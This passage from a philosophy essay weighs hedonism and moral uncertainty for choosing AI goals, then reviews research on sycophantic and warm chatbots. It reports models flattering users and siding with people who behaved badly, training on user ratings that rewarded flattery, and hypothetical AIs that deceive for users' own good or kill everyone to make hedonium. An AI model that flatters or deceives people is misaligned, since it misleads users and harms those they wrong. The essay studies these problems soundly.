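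### What a single-minded hedonist would do to people

In another essay, Carlsmith compares utilitarianism with Yudkowsky's best-known imaginary AI, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which kills everyone to use their atoms. A hedonistic utilitarian with enough power would have the same reason to kill everyone, because the atoms in human bodies could produce far more pleasure as hedonium.

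Carlsmith thinks human ethics includes something that both of these agents lack. We give some weight to what others want, even if we don't share their values, and we respect boundaries around their bodies, homes and property. If Maria collects stamps, a utilitarian may regret that she doesn't do something more enjoyable, but most people think how she spends her free time is her own business. Carlsmith imagines a group of law-abiding people whose favourite hobby is making paperclips, and says a liberal society should tolerate them too.

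He still thinks it matters what fills the universe. If these people peacefully acquired nearly all the resources and turned the galaxies into paperclips, he would consider it a catastrophic waste, even if everyone else kept a comfortable home. But he thinks wasting an empty galaxy is a different kind of wrong from killing people and taking what belongs to them.

A hedonist who isn't a utilitarian can agree with most of this. She could want an AI to make hedonium only in distant galaxies that nobody is using, or only with everyone's consent. Carlsmith's objection therefore applies to an AI that maximises happiness by any available means, but it doesn't show that hedonism is false.

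The AI might also make its mistake permanent. If hedonism is false and the AI replaced everyone with hedonium, nobody would be left to discover the mistake. Even if it kept people alive, it might make them so content that they never objected. A decision not to make hedonium could also become permanent, if a civilisation used up its resources in other ways or taught every generation to find the idea absurd. That would be a terrible loss if hedonism is true, but as long as people are alive and can argue about it, they have some chance of changing course.

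### Choosing a goal under moral uncertainty

We might have to make decisions about powerful AI before anyone has settled whether hedonism is true. One approach is to give each moral view a probability and choose the option with the highest expected value. Suppose we give hedonism a probability of 0.4 and a plural view, on which friendship, knowledge and variety also matter, a probability of 0.6. Both views score three ways of using the universe's resources, with 100 as the best of the three:

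| Use of resources | Hedonism | Plural view | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hedonium | 100 | 0 | (0.4 × 100) + (0.6 × 0) = 40 |
| All varied lives | 10 | 100 | (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × 100) = 64 |
| Half and half | 55 | 90 | (0.4 × 55) + (0.6 × 90) = 76 |

The even split does best because the plural view has diminishing returns. Half the resources can achieve most of what matters on that view, so giving the other half to hedonium lowers its score by only 10 points. If the plural view's score were proportional to the resources used for varied lives, the split would score 50 on that view. The split's expected value would then be 22 + 30 = 52, and devoting everything to varied lives would be better.

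Waiting might be better still. If we could first find out which view was true, we would get 100 either way, which is 24 points more than the split. Waiting would then be worthwhile as long as the delay lost us less than that. This is a strong reason not to let an AI commit itself to any single goal early on, but it depends on whether we can expect to learn more, and philosophers have disagreed about hedonism for over two thousand years.

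The ranking also depends on the assumption that 100 points mean the same on both views. Suppose that more is at stake if hedonism is true, because a universe of hedonium would contain such an enormous amount of happiness, and that we therefore multiply all of hedonism's scores by ten:

- All hedonium: (0.4 × 1,000) + (0.6 × 0) = 400
- All varied lives: (0.4 × 100) + (0.6 × 100) = 100
- Half and half: (0.4 × 550) + (0.6 × 90) = 274

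The option that was worst is now the best, although the probabilities haven't changed. In this example, the split does best only if we multiply hedonism's scores by a number between a third and three. Above three, everything should go to hedonium, and below a third, everything should go to varied lives.

Hedonism doesn't determine which number to use, because multiplying all its scores by ten doesn't change how it ranks options or gambles between them. MacAskill and Moorhouse define value using gambles, so we can use their definition to measure how much better one future is than another on a given view, but not to compare a unit of value on one view with a unit on another.

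One way to fix the scales is to give both views a maximum of 100, which seems fair because neither view gets more influence by implying that more is at stake. But this may treat the future as equally important on both views when it hardly matters on one of them. We could instead choose something that is valuable on both views, such as an ordinary pleasant afternoon, and assume that it is worth the same on each. A hedonist who adds up happiness would then say that a universe of hedonium is worth an astronomical number of afternoons, so hedonism could decide the matter even if we were almost certain that it was false. If hedonism had a probability of only 0.01 and its scores were multiplied by 1,000, hedonium would still have an expected value of 1,000, against 100 + 99 = 199 for varied lives.

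We could avoid comparing scales by dividing the resources between the views in proportion to their probabilities. Here, 40% would go to hedonium and 60% to varied lives. But the split would be the same even if far more were at stake on one view than on the other, and some people will think we should take that difference into account.

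## Studies of AI systems that serve what users want

Today's AI assistants raise a smaller version of the same problem. When someone asks a chatbot whether to quit her job or forgive her brother, the answer depends on how its developers trained it, and they trained it partly to give answers that people like.

### What a rating records

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback:

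1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these preferences by giving each answer a score.
3. They adjust the assistant so that its answers get higher scores.

In a common version, if two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a 2-point lead means about an 88% chance. The scores therefore summarise which answers people prefer and don't measure what happened to anyone afterwards.

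Suppose a man tells an AI system that his sister has stopped speaking to him because he skipped her wedding. One answer assures him that he had good reasons, and another suggests that he apologise. He rates them before acting on either, and long before he knows whether she will forgive him. He may try to judge which answer will do him more good, but that means predicting his own feelings, which people often do badly. He is more likely to choose the answer he enjoyed reading.

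### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and soon withdrew the update because it flattered people too much. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't.

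In a follow-up post, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs give them 4 and 9:

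- Main signal 80%, thumbs 20%: frank 7.2, flattering 6.6
- Main signal 50%, thumbs 50%: frank 6.0, flattering 7.5

Neither signal has changed, but training now favours flattery.

OpenAI also tests promising models on a small number of users before releasing them. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. These all measure what people like or come back to, so they are unlikely to reveal that people like something too much. Futurism reports that OpenAI overrode expert testers' doubts about the update.

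We can learn little about well-being from the incident, since it doesn't show whether the update made anyone less happy. OpenAI said the answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous". A hedonist would think this was bad for users only if the insincere support made them feel worse in the end.

### Flattery and quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how flattery affects people who ask for advice. The 11 models they tested endorsed what users had done 49% more often than human advisers did. Some requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that the poster behaved badly, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The Decoder describes one person who had hung rubbish on a tree because a park had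 no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 Americans to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI. One version endorsed the user's behaviour and the other disapproved of it. On 7-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" than the others, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to come back for similar advice.

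The effects on judgement were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined that someone else's quarrel was their own. These effects were about the same whether participants believed the advice came from an AI or a person. When participants wrote to the person they had quarrelled with, 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering advice.

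These experiments compare flattery with disapproval, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from flattery. The disapproving advice may have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been without any advice. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version because participants often took neutral answers as approval.

The studies measured judgements and intentions, not well-being, so we would need further facts to say who was better off, and which facts depends on the theory. A hedonist needs to know how people felt over the following months. Apologising is unpleasant for an hour, but it may save a friendship that is pleasant for years, or a miserable one that was better lost. A desire theorist needs to know whether the person wanted reconciliation more than he wanted to be right, and whether he still would if he understood how he had behaved. An objective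 list theorist who counts friendship and self-knowledge has the most reason to think that flattery did harm, because it seems to have damaged both. But part of what is wrong with the flattering advice is that somebody else never got an apology, which is a harm to that person and not to the user.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral version and followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about matters where uncritical approval could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

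People who used the flattering version felt better after their conversations than people who used the neutral one, but they were slightly less satisfied with their offline social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They spent just as much time with other people, so they were probably less satisfied because they had started comparing those people with the AI. The neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, but in the flattering group this gap was only 0.13 points.

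Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference between the versions in how good or bad people felt in general. On this evidence, a hedonist should say that three weeks of flattery did people no detectable harm and gave them some pleasant conversations. Someone who thinks well-being is satisfaction with one's life has a reason to think they were slightly worse off. An objective list theorist may be unsure, because being less satisfied with one's friends isn't the same as having worse friendships, though it could lead to them.

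For a desire theorist, it matters whom people wanted support from. In a separate survey of 228 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, respondents valued understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI. Users of the flattering AI got plenty of both, but not from the people they wanted them from.

Another 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Each conversation had only three exchanges, so these choices were first impressions, much like the ratings developers use for training.

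### Chatbots that behave like friends

First impressions of an AI may mislead, and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines how they change. The researchers made five versions of the model Llama-3.1-70B by adjusting its internal activity. The coldest was formal and impersonal, while the warmest joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to use for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation.

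In the first session, people found the warmer versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. People never found the warm versions more helpful.

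Attachment followed a different course. Kirk and colleagues asked people each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Those with warm versions were about 6 points sadder, and sadness rose over the month with every version, but faster with the warm ones. Kirk and colleagues treat this sadness as a measure of wanting and the ratings after each conversation as a measure of liking, and sorted participants by how the two changed:

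| | Wanted the AI more over time | Did not want it more |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it more over time | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liked it less | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Some people wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern also seen in addiction. Making the AI warm rather than cold led about one more person in every 23 to show this pattern, an increase of roughly 4 percentage points. When a warm AI also discussed people's emotional lives with them, the increase was one person in 11.

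But people are sad when a good holiday ends because they liked it, so sadness at an ending isn't quite the wanting that Berridge studied in rats. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI, and the warm versions were still more engaging than the cold ones after a month. Better evidence of wanting is that people who had used a warm version became more interested in having AI companions in future, by about 6 points out of 100. When the study ended, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, but warm versions didn't lead to more goodbyes overall than cold ones.

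This trial came closer than the others to measuring what a hedonist cares about. Participants reported their mood immediately before and after each conversation, and warm versions improved it by about 2.5 points more than cold ones, though the benefit shrank over the month. At the beginning and end of the month, participants also answered questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being, and warmth made no detectable difference to their answers. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, so an effect as large as the one Allcott's team found for leaving Facebook is unlikely.

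A hedonist should conclude that, for the average user, the warmth of the AI hardly mattered. The warm versions do better on a simple desire theory, because they created a desire for more conversation and then satisfied it every weekday. As with Parfit's addict, people's desires about their lives as a whole may be a better guide, but participants' sadness and interest in future companions don't show whether they were glad to have become attached.

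Objective list theorists will ask whether the attachment was a friendship. People with warm versions saw their AI as more of a friend and less of a tool, by about 14 points out of 100, and were somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. If friendship requires someone who cares back and the AI doesn't care, then these users felt they had a friend when they didn't. Their situation would resemble that of Kagan's deceived businessman, except that they knew they were talking to an AI.

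### Whether heavy use makes people lonely

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI also ran a four-week randomised trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke, how engaging the voice was, and whether the conversations were personal. None of these variations had a significant effect on loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. Since everybody used a chatbot, the trial doesn't show what would have happened without one.

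People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on the four measures. Heavy use may be bad for people, or people who are already lonely may talk to chatbots more. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use at random, so the trial can't separate the two explanations.

In contrast, the earlier *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people who sent a chatbot more messages during one week had a larger fall in loneliness, although the result was barely statistically significant. The pleasure of being heard may fade, as the appeal of Kirk's warm versions did. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users for about a year and reports that those who used Character.AI more for companionship later had lower well-being, partly because they spent less time with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey. The analysis adjusted for those who didn't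 respond, but the study did not randomly assign people to use companions.

The three theories also differ on how to interpret these measures. Loneliness is an unpleasant feeling, so it matters on all three. Seeing fewer people matters to a hedonist only if it makes someone feel worse, whereas an objective list theorist may count it as a loss even for a user who is content with her chatbot. Dependence is bad on an informed desire theory if the user would rather not be dependent, though some users may not mind it.

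### What developers could aim at instead

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said that it would give much more weight to "long-term user satisfaction". Kirk's trial suggests this may be an improvement, because ratings from the fourth week would have favoured warmth much less than ratings from the first day. But a developer that measures long-term satisfaction by whether people keep coming back will reward attachment, which grew during the trial, instead of enjoyment, which fell. Even sincere satisfaction with a chatbot is different from happiness, because someone can be pleased with a product that makes almost no difference to how her life feels.

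How often people follow the advice is no better a measure of whether it helps them. In a trial with 2,302 British participants, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found that 75% of those who had discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes said they had followed its advice, but their well-being did not improve.

Developers can also write down principles instead of relying on ratings alone, though someone still has to decide what to write about users' good. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals to teach its models to apply a document called the Model Spec. Anthropic developed a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its own answers using written principles and then learns from the revisions.

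Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, think that developers have concentrated too much on preventing harm. Their group, which includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants AI systems to help people flourish. They mention health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships as parts of flourishing, which sounds like an objective list. But they don't want to impose a single idea of the good life, and say that users and communities should choose what a system aims at. One person might want an assistant that just does what she asks. Another might authorise hers to hold her to her long-term goals, even when she would rather do something else. They call this kind of help "consented guidance", and contrast it with guidance towards goals that somebody else has set.

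This proposal is less neutral between theories of well-being than it seems. An assistant that helps people act on their considered goals follows something close to Parfit's version of desire theory, and pursuing such goals can make a person less happy, as it did Ines. A hedonist could still accept the proposal for practical reasons, for example because people know more about what they enjoy than a company does. She could also accept it because she thinks people have a right to run their own lives, even if they run them badly.

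Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that developers shouldn't aim at people's combined preferences. They point out that people say they want accurate and honest AI but reward answers that agree with them. They propose instead a fixed minimum for every system, which is to solve the user's actual problem as competently as possible within the limits of accuracy, honesty and the law. Users may choose the system's language and manner, and may decide between legitimate goals, but they can't choose to have it lie to them. Kazeev and Phan would judge a business plan by whether the business survives and advice about a quarrel by whether the relationship recovers, not by whether the user liked the answer.

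This fixed minimum isn't a theory of well-being either, because the user still decides which outcome counts, and honesty limits how the assistant may pursue it. Kazeev and Phan explain why honesty has to be a limit rather than one goal among others. Overconfidence helps many people persist, so an AI that aimed only at good results would learn to deceive people for their own good. It would exaggerate a treatment's benefits to make patients more likely to take it, or inflate its praise to keep a runner training for her marathon. Kazeev and Phan regard this as the counterpart of sycophancy, which is deception for the sake of approval.

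Hedonists will find this limit hard to justify as a fixed rule. A hedonistic utilitarian who wants the three sisters' aunt to keep her secret should also want an assistant to tell a comforting lie whenever the lie makes people happier overall. She can reply that everyone would stop trusting an assistant that sometimes told kind lies, and that this would reduce happiness by more than the lies increased it. That is a good argument for a general policy of honesty, but it depends on people finding out about the lies. An objective list theorist who counts being deceived as bad for a person doesn't need this argument, though she may still think a large enough benefit could outweigh that harm.

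Both papers favor what people want on reflection over what they reward in the moment. They differ over a user who, on reflection, wants to hear that her novel is brilliant when it isn't. Laukkonen and colleagues allow people to choose a system that follows instructions indiscriminately, so they seem to have little reason to refuse her. Kazeev and Phan would let the assistant dwell on the novel's best chapter, but not call the book brilliant.

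### Paternalism and exploitation

Critics can accuse developers of paternalism if an assistant overrides a user's wishes for her own good. They can also object if it gives her whatever she responds to, because it may then exploit weaknesses she would rather not have, such as a craving for approval.

Declining to flatter someone isn't paternalistic in itself. A friend who won't call your novel brilliant hasn't stopped you from doing anything, and you can ask someone else. Steering you without telling you is different, as when an assistant makes its replies duller each evening to get you to call your sister instead. Laukkonen and colleagues object to such hidden steering even if it works. A company's decision not to flatter also differs from a friend's because it affects millions of people at once, many of whom may have no equally good alternative.

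The charge of exploitation is strongest where the product creates the desire it satisfies. In Kirk's trial, people who had become sadder at parting from their AI were also more interested in AI companions in the future. A company that defends a warm chatbot by saying that users want one is relying partly on a desire the chatbot produced. But people also acquire a taste for coffee by drinking it or for crime novels by reading them, and nobody has wronged them. To show exploitation, a critic has to add that the product harms its users, or that they would disown the desire if they thought about it.

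The trials provide only weak evidence of harm. Ibrahim's users lost about 0.2 points of social satisfaction, and using a warm version caused no measurable loss in Kirk's trial. But averages can hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose a chatbot lowers the well-being of one user in a thousand by three standard deviations and doesn't affect anyone else. The average falls by 0.003 standard deviations, far too little for Kirk's trial to detect, and only about two of its participants would have been harmed. With a hundred million users, the same chatbot would badly harm a hundred thousand people. Both Kirk and Cheng mention cases where people have linked chatbots to the self-harm or suicide of vulnerable users.

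Asking users to choose would seem to avoid both charges, but Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that it is enough, because most of their participants chose flattery even after trying the alternatives. They suggest testing whether warnings about its effects would change people's minds. If people still chose flattery after learning that it might make their friends seem a little less satisfying, it would be hard to overrule them for their own sake, because a hedonist could cite no measured loss of happiness and a desire theorist would count their informed choice in favour of flattery.

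A better reason to limit flattery is that it affects people who never agreed to it. The man who skipped the wedding may be content to hear that he was right, but his sister is still waiting for an apology. Mill, although a hedonist, thought society may restrict people's freedom to protect others, but not merely for their own good. Limiting flattery to protect the sister isn't paternalism. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before a model's release, and this argument supports that proposal even if flattery doesn't harm users.

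Developers will still face cases in which only the user's own good is at stake. Suppose Ines, on one of her bad mornings, asks an assistant whether she should go back to the seed company. An assistant that had learned from her ratings would probably tell her what she hoped to hear then. One that aimed at her happiness would tell her to go back, and one that aimed at her considered goals would tell her to stay with her project. An assistant could instead tell her truthfully how often such projects fail and how people feel after giving them up, then help with whichever she chose. That would avoid deceiving her or deciding for her, but the assistant would still have to choose which fact to mention first, and the order could influence her.
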